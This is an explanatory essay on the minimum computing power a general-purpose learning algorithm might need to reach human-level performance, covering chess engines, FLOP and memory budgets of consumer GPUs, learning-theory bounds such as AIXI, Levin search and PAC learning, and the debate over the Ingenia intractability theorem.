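# How much computing power a general-purpose learning algorithm needs to match human performance on ordinary computers

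## The question, its terms and its units

A general-purpose learning algorithm acquires skill in many tasks from data or experience, with little built in for any one of them. The methods that produce today's chatbots are a familiar example. Nobody knows how little computation such an algorithm needs to match human performance, or whether an ordinary home computer could supply it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the range of human intellectual ability), gives regulation as one reason the answer matters. A government could much more plausibly monitor programs that need thousands of high-end chips than programs that fit on a gaming PC.

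*Measuring hardware overhang*, an essay of August 2020, reports that Stockfish 8, a free chess program, reaches the rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion in 1997, at about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. The result comes from slowing the program down on modern hardware, not from running it on a 1994 machine. By contrast, the most capable general systems learn on thousands of chips in data centres. The difference might arise because chess is an easy problem that only looks hard to people, because general learning inherently needs a lot of computing power, or because today's methods for it are wasteful. Each explanation leads to a different guess about what a home computer could do with better software.

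### Learners, engines and machines

Stockfish is a specialised engine, a program that people designed for one task. The programmers of version 8 wrote rules for judging a position, such as how much weight to give a pawn or an exposed king, and the program searches ahead through possible moves and uses those rules to score the positions it reaches. A general learner starts without such rules and has to learn how to judge positions from recorded games or from practice. A network that has learned only chess can only play chess, but the learning method is general because it would have produced a Go player if the practice games had been Go.

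The generality factor is how many times more computation a general learner needs than a specialised engine of equal strength. Counting only computer operations distorts this comparison, because it leaves out the years of thought that programmers put into a specialised engine like the chess program Stockfish.

Commodity hardware is a computer or graphics card that an ordinary buyer can purchase. This definition has become hard to apply to the most expensive cards. NVIDIA launched its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in 2025 at $1,999. By September 2026 the cheapest American listings had passed $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). A month later Lilly (2026), in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*, reported that an NVIDIA executive had said the card was still shipping, though in tight supply. Anyone can still buy one,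 but few households would. A claim about "a home computer" is therefore vague unless it names the machine and the year.

### What "matching human performance" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a system matches human performance if it plays one game about as well as people do. In a broader sense, it must score as high as people on a set of benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test problems. This standard depends heavily on which people took the tests, since paid crowd workers and specialists can get very different scores. In the broadest sense, the system must match people at all intellectual work, including kinds that nobody has written a test for.

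Success at a game is weak evidence about performance on other tasks. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a 2018 remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than a person. Christiano thought science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but it was unclear how much better.

Estimates do not always rise with the level of performance required. The same essay sets a very high bar, the ability to invent new science and technology on a par with the mathematician John von Neumann, and concludes from a comparison with the brain that 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second would be more than enough. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people predicting the needs of a system with a much lower bar gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷, which is 3,000 times as much. The essay tentatively suggests that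 a greatly enlarged version of today's language models, which could be huge, might clear the lower bar by brute force, whereas von Neumann's level would require new ideas. If that is right, the two figures reflect different methods as well as tasks of different difficulty.

The definition also has to include speed. If a machine is allowed five times as long as a person, it needs only a fifth of the operations per second that it would need to finish in the same time as the person. This trade-off is exact in chess, where a program's effort is the number of nodes, or positions, that it examines during its search. A computer running at half the speed examines the same number if it has twice as long. Comparisons with human champions therefore have to set the time allowed, usually by following tournament conditions.

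### Running compute and training compute

Running compute is the computation a trained system uses while it works. Training compute is the total computation used to produce the system, including practice games, and it can differ greatly from running compute.

Suppose a neural network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP to give one answer, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Learning from one example takes roughly three times as many, because the training procedure also works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust it. Training on 10¹² examples therefore takes 3 × 10²² FLOP. A good gaming card from 2022, which performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second, could give about 8,000 answers a second with the trained network, but would need eleven and a half years to train it.

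*Measuring hardware overhang* points out that real neural networks also take orders of magnitude more computation to create than to run. A data centre can train a network once, and copies can then run on many slower machines. "Could a home computer do it?" is therefore two questions, because a home computer may be able to run a network that it could not train.

The essay's title refers to an overhang, a situation in which existing computers would suffice for a task if better software were available. If the slowed-down runs are a fair guide, chess had an overhang in 1994, because the desktop was already fast enough for a program that did not yet exist. Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed for a fixed level of performance, uses up an overhang.

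### Bounds and estimates

A lower bound is an amount of computation below which a task is impossible. Establishing one takes a proof that covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. For example, finding the largest of *n* different numbers by comparing them in pairs takes at least *n* − 1 comparisons, because each comparison can rule out only one number. An upper bound is an amount known to be enough, usually because an existing system does the task with that amount. Going down the list and keeping the largest number so far uses exactly *n* − 1 comparisons, so the two bounds are equal for this problem, although they are far apart for intellectual work.

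Stockfish's result is an upper bound on the computing power needed to match Kasparov at chess. *Measuring hardware overhang* puts the speed at which Stockfish reaches his rating at 68 million instructions per second, but the experiment doesn't rule out a better program that needs a tenth of that. The essay predicts diminishing returns on so slow a machine, but this is a judgement about what programmers are likely to achieve and doesn't prove that chess requires a minimum speed near that figure. Failure to match human performance doesn't establish a lower bound either. If no program does a scientist's job on a gaming PC, the PC may be too slow or the programs may not be good enough.

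The human brain is a harder case because translating the activity of neurons and synapses into FLOP takes a chain of guesses. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on running compute, because whatever computation the brain performs is enough for human-level work. The essay labels all its numbers Fermi estimates, meaning rough calculations from rounded inputs. It also allows that the same algorithm may suit neurons much better than silicon, or the reverse. The number given for the upper bound is therefore an estimate that could be too high or too low.

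### Measuring strength: the Elo formula

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or ten points won for each point lost. Every further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again.

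Testers use the formula in reverse by playing a long match between two programs, taking the average score *s*, and calculating the rating difference as 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)). A program that scores 75 per cent is about 191 points stronger than its opponent. At full speed on 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400, against 2850 for Kasparov. That 550-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 0.96 for the program. This score should be treated with some caution because modern programs get their ratings almost entirely from games against other programs, so the comparison with Kasparov depends on how well testers have aligned the program and human rating scales.

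### Measuring machines

FLOP/s, the number of FLOP per second, is the usual measure of speed for graphics cards and for neural networks, whose computations are mostly multiplications and additions. Older computers are rated in MIPS, millions of processor instructions per second. An instruction might add two numbers, fetch a number from memory or jump to another part of the program. Some instructions take longer than others, so a MIPS figure depends on the mix of instructions in the test, and by the mid-1980s engineers were mocking MIPS as a meaningless measure of processor speed.

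Memory size and bandwidth also matter. Size, measured in bytes, limits how much data a program can hold in memory at once. Bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from memory each second, and it determines the speed of any program that goes through a lot of data and does little with each piece.

The GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, makes a convenient yardstick. NVIDIA lists 16,384 small arithmetic units for it, with a top clock speed of 2.52 billion cycles a second. Each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, which gives

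16,384 × 2.52 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the card can do about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day and 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which calls for a data centre, would take the card about 38,000 years.

The yearly budget of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP assumes that the card's arithmetic units are always busy and work on 32-bit numbers. A program that keeps them busy 40 per cent of the time performs about 10²¹ FLOP in a year. A program that can use lower precision can perform more, because the card also has tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA gives their peak speed as 1.65 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers with 32-bit sums, and 6.6 × 10¹⁴ on 8-bit numbers. Depending on the program, the budget may therefore be two or three times too high or up to eight times too low. That is accurate enough for questions whose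 candidate answers differ by factors of a thousand.

The card holds 24 gigabytes and reads about 10¹² bytes a second, so it can read its whole memory about 42 times a second. Dividing its peak arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives 82 FLOP per byte. A program that does less arithmetic than that on each byte it fetches leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time.

In October 2026, *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* (Bendle, 2026) called the RTX 5090 the best card a consumer could get. Using this newer card as the yardstick instead of the older one makes little difference. The table compares both cards with an Intel 486DX4-100, the 1994 desktop processor in the chess comparison. The figures for the cards are NVIDIA's peak rates and multiples of them.

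| | 486DX4-100 (1994) | RTX 4090 (2022) | RTX 5090 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | about 70 MIPS | 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Total in a day | 6 × 10¹² instructions | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 9.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Total in a year | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ instructions | 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Memory | varied by machine | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | varied by machine | 1.0 × 10¹² bytes/s | 1.8 × 10¹² bytes/s |

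Instructions and FLOP are not interchangeable, so dividing across the first row does not show that the RTX 4090 is 1.2 million times as fast as the 486. In 1959 Jack Gibson of IBM worked out a typical mix of instructions, drawn mainly from scientific programs. Even in that mix, arithmetic on decimal numbers made up only about 12 per cent of instructions, while loading and storing made up 31 per cent and branches, the jumps from one part of a program to another, 17 per cent. A classical chess program relies even more on whole numbers, logic and branches.

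The choice of unit changes how these processors compare. The RTX 4090 runs at half its decimal rate on whole numbers, which cuts its apparent lead over the 486 to about 590,000 times. The RTX 5090 handles both at the same speed, so its peak rate is 27 per cent higher than the 4090's for decimal arithmetic and two and a half times as high for whole numbers. Stockfish wouldn't benefit much from either gain, because a graphics card gets its speed from doing the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, and a chess search keeps branching. A neural network on a 486 has the opposite problem, because it needs millions of multiplications and the processor does them one at a time.

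## What mathematics proves about the cost of learning in general

Mathematicians can describe a learner more general than any that engineers have built, as long as they ignore how much computing power it would need. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described one that predicts a sequence of bits. His method, Solomonoff induction, starts with every program that a given computer can run and keeps those whose output begins with the bits seen so far. A program *l* bits long gets the weight 2^(−*l*), so each extra bit halves the weight. If M(*x*) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*, the probability that a 1 comes next is M(*x*1)/M(*x*).

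Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A program that repeats "01" forever might be 20 bits long, while one that prints these ten bits and then only 1s might be 35. The repeating program gets 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much weight, so the method assigns a high probability to the next bit being 0.

The method needs very little data. If the shortest program that computes the sequence's true probabilities is *K* bits long, the expected sum of the squared errors in the method's predictions is at most 0.347 × *K*, even over an infinite sequence. For a 1,000-bit program, that limit is 347.

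But no computer can carry out this method. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can approximate M(*x*) by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimate will rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell from the estimate how far below that value it still is.

Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, repeatedly takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. At step *k* of a task that ends at step *m*, it chooses

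*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q*) 2^(−*l*(*q*)),

where the last sum runs over every program *q* that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The sum over programs gives each possible future a weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The other sums average over what the environment might do, and each "max" picks the agent's best action at that point. Joel Veness and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), describe AIXI as only asymptotically computable, so it defines ideal behaviour without giving a usable algorithm.

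### Searching for the fastest program

A general method that finishes has to take account of a program's running time as well as its length. In 1973 Leonid Levin published such a method for inversion problems, such as factoring a large number, where an answer is easy to check but may be hard to find. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of length *l* bits the fraction 2^(−*l*) of the computer's time, and stops when a program's answer passes the check. If the best program is *l* bits long and takes *t* steps, including the check, the search finishes within about 2^*l* × *t* steps.

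The factor 2^*l* stays the same however large the number to be factored, so theorists call the method optimal up to a constant. But for a program of 100 bits, less than 13 characters of text, that constant is 1.3 × 10³⁰. Counting each step as one operation, an RTX 4090, the 2022 gaming card, would need nearly 500 million years at its peak rate for each step the program itself takes. In one year, the card could find a program of about 51 bits that takes a million steps.

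In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Hutter removed the large multiplier and extended the method beyond inversion problems. The algorithm divides its time between three jobs. It searches through all possible proofs for ones showing that some program *p* solves the problem within a time *t*ₚ, it calculates those time limits for the input at hand, and it runs the most promising program found so far. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, writes the total time for an input *x* as at most

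5 × *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d* × (time to calculate *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*,

with *d* = 40 × 2^(*l*(*p*) + *l*(*t*ₚ)) and *c* = 40 × 2^(*l*(*f*) + 1) × O(*l*(*f*)²), where *f* is the proof and *l*(*f*) its length in bits. The method is therefore only five times slower than the best provably correct program, once the other two terms have become negligible. Hutter had to restrict the promise to programs with provable time limits because, as *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2001) explains, Manuel Blum had shown that some problems have no fastest program at all, only an endless series of faster ones.

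A proof of 1,000 bits is about 125 characters long, which is very short for a formal proof about a program. For a proof of that length, *c* is about 9 × 10³⁰⁸ steps if the unspecified constant in O(*l*(*f*)²) is set to 1. The RTX 4090 would take about 3 × 10²⁸⁷ years to run that many steps. The factor of five is a fair description of the slowdown only for tasks on which the best program needs more than 10³⁰⁸ steps.

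These figures are upper bounds from very slow methods, and a method that is better at choosing which programs to try could need far less computation.

### A version of AIXI that runs

Veness and colleagues built such a method by replacing both of AIXI's impossible parts. Planning alone would require too much computation even if the computer knew the rules of its environment. One test game in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) is a version of Pacman in which the player sees only part of the maze. Each step uses 2 bits for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward, which allows 2²⁶, or 67 million, combinations. Three steps allow 3 × 10²³ combinations, which the RTX 4090 would take more than a century to count.

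The approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, instead samples possible futures using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had already made popular. It simulates sequences of actions and their outcomes, favoring actions that have done well so far while still exploring those it has tried less.

For prediction, context tree weighting (CTW) replaces the sum over all programs with a sum over prediction suffix trees. Such a tree uses the last few bits of experience to give a probability for the next bit, and the number of bits it uses depends on their values. There are 26 possible trees with a depth of at most three and 458,330 with a depth of at most five. CTW averages the predictions of all of them, with more weight on simpler trees. An algebraic shortcut lets it do this by updating only one node per level for each bit, which is six nodes at depth five.

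The experiments ran on a workstation from about 2009 with two quad-core Intel Xeon processors. Without being given the rules, the agent learned to play close to optimally at noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, and at Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against an opponent using a game-theoretically optimal strategy. In Pacman it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when that would have been to its advantage.

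Veness and colleagues say that the approximation can largely preserve AIXI's generality. This fairly describes the method, since the same learner handled a maze and a card game, but the learner can find a much narrower range of patterns than AIXI can. A tree of limited depth cannot use events older than its window, and it cannot represent arithmetic compactly. The experiments show that a learner with almost no built-in knowledge of a game can master very small games on a single machine, but this is far from human performance on anything people find difficult.

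### Limits that apply to every learner

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert first proved in the 1990s, are the best-known negative results about learning. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over problems. For example, a rule might label each of the eight possible three-bit inputs 0 or 1. After a learner has seen the labels of five inputs, eight rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other three. If all eight are equally likely, every prediction about an unseen input has a 50 per cent chance of being right, whatever the learner's method.

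Extra computing power would not help this learner, because the labels it has seen contain no information about those it hasn't. The theorems are therefore about missing information and set no minimum on computation. They also assume a uniform distribution, which anyone who expects the future to resemble the past rejects. Solomonoff induction instead gives short programs more weight.

In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced a framework for learning that takes computing time into account, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown rule from some known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples. It must do so in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, 1/ε and 1/δ. Theorists call a problem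 intractable if no polynomial-time method solves it.

The framework separates the need for data from the need for computation. If the unknown rule is a program of at most 1,000 bits, about 70,000 examples are enough for 99 per cent accuracy with 99 per cent confidence, because any program within that limit that fits them all is very likely to be accurate. Finding one that fits is difficult because there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ candidates.

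For some classes of rule, cryptography gives strong reason to think that no fast learning method exists. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed this in 1989 using public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. One such rule turns an encrypted message into one bit of the original. Anyone can produce labelled examples of this rule by encrypting messages they already know. A learner that used these examples to predict new labels even slightly better than chance would therefore help to break the encryption. A neural network with only a few layers can compute some of these rules.

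The conclusion depends on the code being secure, which nobody has proved. It is also weak evidence about human-level ability, because people cannot decrypt messages without the key either. A machine could therefore match people at the work they do without solving any such problem.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short, computable program could replace Solomonoff induction, and proved that powerful predictors must be complex. The theorem limits how short a learning program can be, not how fast it can run. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The predictor is wrong every time, yet the program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to *n* bits must therefore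 be at least about *n* bits long.

Legg also showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. Very powerful predictors exist, but beyond a moderate level of complexity, a given system of axioms can't prove that any particular predictor is one of them.

The theorem depends mainly on the requirement to learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A short program can learn many complicated sequences if it is allowed to fail on others, and a person would also fail on a sequence designed to defeat them. Even if the theorem did apply with *n* at a million bits, it would require a program of only 125 kilobytes. Such a limit concerns the memory needed for stored knowledge and does not set a minimum number of FLOP.

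Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, made a stronger conjecture, that no efficient universal learning algorithm exists. In Raj's view, an agent needs built-in information about its world, and only evolutionary search can supply it. Raj assumed that a learner as capable as a person needs 400 million bits at the start, a mid-range estimate of the useful information in the human genome. An agent with that information would take 25 years to learn what a person does. Raj calculated that starting without it would require an evolutionary search of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ agent-years, or 170 million years with a billion agents at a time.

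Raj's figure is the nearest thing to a numerical minimum in the theoretical literature on general learning, but Raj presents the principles behind it as hypotheses. The figure also depends heavily on a guess that, from any starting point, the search has to change up to 30 bits together to find an improvement, and so has to test 2³⁰ variants per generation. With 20 bits instead of 30, the total falls by a factor of nearly 700. The figure is in years of agents' experience, and converting it to FLOP would also require guessing how much computation an agent performs in a year.

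### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They say their analysis gives a reliable lower bound on the real difficulty of building such a system from human data.

The argument imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer draws samples from a distribution D of situations *s* paired with human behaviours *b*. The data contain no errors and no bias. Each situation is a string of up to *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set that people might show in situation *s*. The problem, AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

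- **Given:** a whole number *K* and a way of sampling from D.
- **Task:** find a program of at most *K* bits for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least δ(*n*) over the sampling, satisfies Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of blind guessing. If four of 256 possible behaviours are human-like, it is 1.6 per cent. Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can be very small, but they must be non-negligible, meaning that for large *n* they stay above 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. If *n* is 1,000 and *d* is 2, an advantage of one in a million over guessing is enough, and the method needs to achieve it only once in a million attempts. The engineer also has a guarantee that a suitable algorithm exists. These requirements seem very lenient, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the real task must be harder still.

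The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, whose input is a size limit *k* and samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* has *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size is right with a probability above ½ + 2^(−*n*^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. For *n* = 1,000 and γ = ½, the second case allows an advantage over a coin toss of at most about 3 in 10 billion. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved,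 that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution.

Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, we treat each *x* as a "situation" and each *y* as a "behaviour", set *K* equal to *k*, and give the samples to the method. It returns a program, which we test on fresh samples. We repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score. If a perfect predictor exists, the method will eventually return a program that clearly beats chance. For example, if each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that 7,000 attempts all fail is less than one in a thousand. If no program of the permitted size can beat chance, none of the returned programs will, apart from flukes that enough testing can expose. We can therefore tell from the best score which case holds. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning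 would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that engineers who finish in a reasonable time must have failed to solve the problem, so their systems are at best "decoys" that tests will eventually expose. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language or reasoning. They also argue that dividing cognition into parts would not help, because assembling the parts would itself have to be intractable.

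### The reply and what remains

The weak point is the meaning of D. The problem description defines D as human behaviour, but in the reduction D is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, provided a computer can sample from it in polynomial time. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a learning method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the samples in the reduction. The appendix to the original proof does require a method that succeeds "regardless of the distribution", but this turns AI-by-Learning into the problem of learning any efficiently computable rule from examples, which has been known since Valiant's work to be intractable under the usual assumptions.

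Guerzhoy illustrates the error with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof does not depend on the behaviours being human, so one could replace "human-like AI" with "recognising ImageNet pictures". The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to recognise these pictures, but neural networks have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

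Human writing provides a similar test, where the situation is the text so far and the behaviour is the next word. If 50 words out of a vocabulary of 50,000 would be natural, random guessing succeeds one time in a thousand, and even a crude program that counts which words tend to follow which does far better. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in simple situations but say that the computation required becomes astronomical as *n* grows. They needed to prove that this happens for human behaviour, and the reduction doesn't address that.

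Guerzhoy sees two main obstacles to repairing the proof. A repair would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess. A method whose bias suits that structure may succeed where blind search would fail. Guerzhoy rejects one possible way round this, which is to argue that human behaviour includes rules no learner can discover because people can carry out encryption by hand. People would usually need pen and paper for this, and the rule may become learnable if the data include their working. If the data leave out a secret key, failure to predict the result is unsurprising and has little to do with intelligence.

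According to the reference list in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), the reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their position. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of their 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, van Rooij says that even astronomical resources would not bring AI systems close to human-level cognition. The announcement cites the earlier research as support and does not discuss the objection about D.

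Guerzhoy is right about the mathematics. The theorem still counts against the careless argument that machine learning is bound to reach human level because it can learn anything from enough data. If the standard assumptions hold, no efficient method can learn everything. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved success inevitable and doesn't claim that human behaviour is tractable to learn.

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if producing human-level language users were intractable, either the standard assumption about NP-hard problems is false or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This is a good reason to doubt that the task is impossible in practice, but it gives little reason to think an ordinary computer is enough, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years.

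Even if its proof were sound, the theorem would also leave open whether a home computer could run the finished algorithm *A*. It allows *A* to run in polynomial time, so the claimed difficulty is entirely in training.

It also would not give a number for training. Results of this kind describe how the required computation grows with *n*, which is a poor guide to the amount needed at any one size. A method that takes 2^(*n*/1,000,000) steps is exponential, yet for situations of 10 million bits it needs only 1,024 steps. A method that takes *n*²⁰ steps is polynomial and so counts as tractable, but at 100 bits it would take an RTX 4090 about 4 × 10¹⁸ years. A minimum in FLOP would require a precise definition of the human behaviour to be learned, which nobody has yet written down, and a proof for situations of one stated size.

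## Minimum demands set by the senses and by stored knowledge

Nobody has proved a minimum for human behaviour as a whole, but the demands of sensing and of storing knowledge are easier to estimate. A computer that matches people needs time to read the stream of data their senses take in and room to store the many facts they know.

Critics have used both requirements to argue against what may be the lowest estimates anyone has offered. These come from a late 2021 conversation between the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ngo asked how much better algorithms could get on existing hardware and cited an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold improvement in seven years. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with "less fine motor control". He thought humans might get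 no further than running it on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or a thousand years of work. He gave no calculation for either machine. He argued only that switching to a different algorithm often gains much more than speeding up a fixed one, which is a reason to expect large improvements but doesn't show where they would stop.

### Looking at every pixel

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes repeats what he calls a plausible objection to the 286 claim. The objection is that processing live video requires at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which alone exceeds the 286's clock speed.

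A small greyscale video of 320 by 240 pixels at 30 frames a second contains 2.3 million pixels per second. Intel's fastest 286 ran at 12.5 million cycles a second, which leaves 5.4 cycles for each pixel. Adding one number from memory to a running total takes 7 cycles, so the processor could not keep up with the video if it only calculated each frame's average brightness by adding up the pixels one at a time. A basic filter for finding edges combines each pixel with its eight neighbours, using nine multiplications at 13 cycles each and nine additions at 7, or 180 cycles per pixel. Filtering one frame would therefore take 1.1 seconds, while a ball thrown at 10 metres a second from four metres away arrives in 0.4 seconds.

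The calculation assumes that the program looks at the whole picture every time, but people see sharply only in the central degree or two of their view and move their eyes to take in the rest. A program could similarly check one pixel in 16 to find the ball, then follow it in a window 40 pixels square. At 30 frames a second, the window leaves 260 cycles per pixel, enough for the filter. The remaining 80 cycles would have to cover everything else, from recognising the object to moving the hand. Human-level vision on a 286 therefore still looks very unlikely, though the number of pixels in the picture doesn't prove it impossible.

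The objection does not apply to a system without vision. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second, and the 286 has 500,000 cycles for each character. Research does not require live video either, since the mathematician Lev Pontryagin lost his sight at 14 and became one of the leading topologists of the twentieth century. The objection is also weaker for the later machine, a 1995 home computer. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay on which computers are too small to be dangerous, suggests that this might mean a 90 MHz Pentium. That processor has 39 cycles for each pixel of the same video and gets more done in each cycle than the 286.

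### How much a person has to know

Byrnes adds an objection about memory. A 286 processor can address at most 16 megabytes (MB), and no programmer, however intelligent, can fit more information than that into it. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of knowledge to be enough, and that the processor is too slow to work out missing facts whenever it needs them. The 16 MB limit is exact, but it applies only to memory the processor can address directly. A hard disk could hold more, but each item would take tens of milliseconds to retrieve.

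The case against very small memories is fairly strong. The Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, had 64 kilobytes (KB). *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* notes that a list of 10,000 English words takes about 76 KB, and puts a typical person's vocabulary at 20,000. Compression might make the spellings fit, but the machine would also need to store meanings and grammar. Language programs often represent a word's meaning by a list of 100 or more numbers, and even at one byte per number, 512 KB holds the meanings of only about 5,000 words. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that conversed about toy blocks, used roughly half a megabyte and had a vocabulary of fewer than 500 words. The essay concludes that 512 KB probably cannot support fluent language, but does not prove it.

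In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on how fast people learn and forget to estimate that an adult remembers around 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB. This is at the low end of estimates of what an adult knows. It is more than seven times the memory a 286 processor can address, but it would have fitted easily on the hard disk of a 1995 home computer.

Byrnes got a figure 80 times higher by comparing people with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes (GB) and that it holds 100 times as much information as any person about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and the like. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up 1 GB. If that knowledge fills about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, the whole cortex holds about 10 GB. As a check, Byrnes calculated that someone who permanently stored 100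 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which seemed if anything too high.

A reader then pointed to Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At a megabyte each, the books come to 9 GB, or perhaps 3 GB if Peek's brain stored whole words instead of letters. Peek also memorised telephone books, which compress badly. In June 2024 Byrnes called the 10 GB limit shaky and replaced it with 100 GB. The change raises the estimate of how much a brain can hold but has little effect on the minimum storage needed, since people do skilled work without Peek's memory.

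Another reader objected that the comparison with GPT-3 is circular, because it rests on the premise that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires. Byrnes replied by asking what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain, given that fairly good programs for recognising speech, labelling images or controlling robots each compress to less than 1 GB. That is a reasonable challenge, although fairly good performance is still below human level.

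All these figures describe what people remember, including faces, tunes and gossip that most work doesn't need. A machine that only had to match a tax lawyer at tax law could do without most of it. The argument that 16 MB is too little is therefore convincing for a machine that must handle anything an adult can, but much weaker for one with a narrow job.

### From bits to the size of a model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To measure how much each parameter can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented millions of people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Specifying these facts takes about 47 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on biographies written from the facts, then used how well each model predicted them to calculate the minimum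 number of bits it must have stored.

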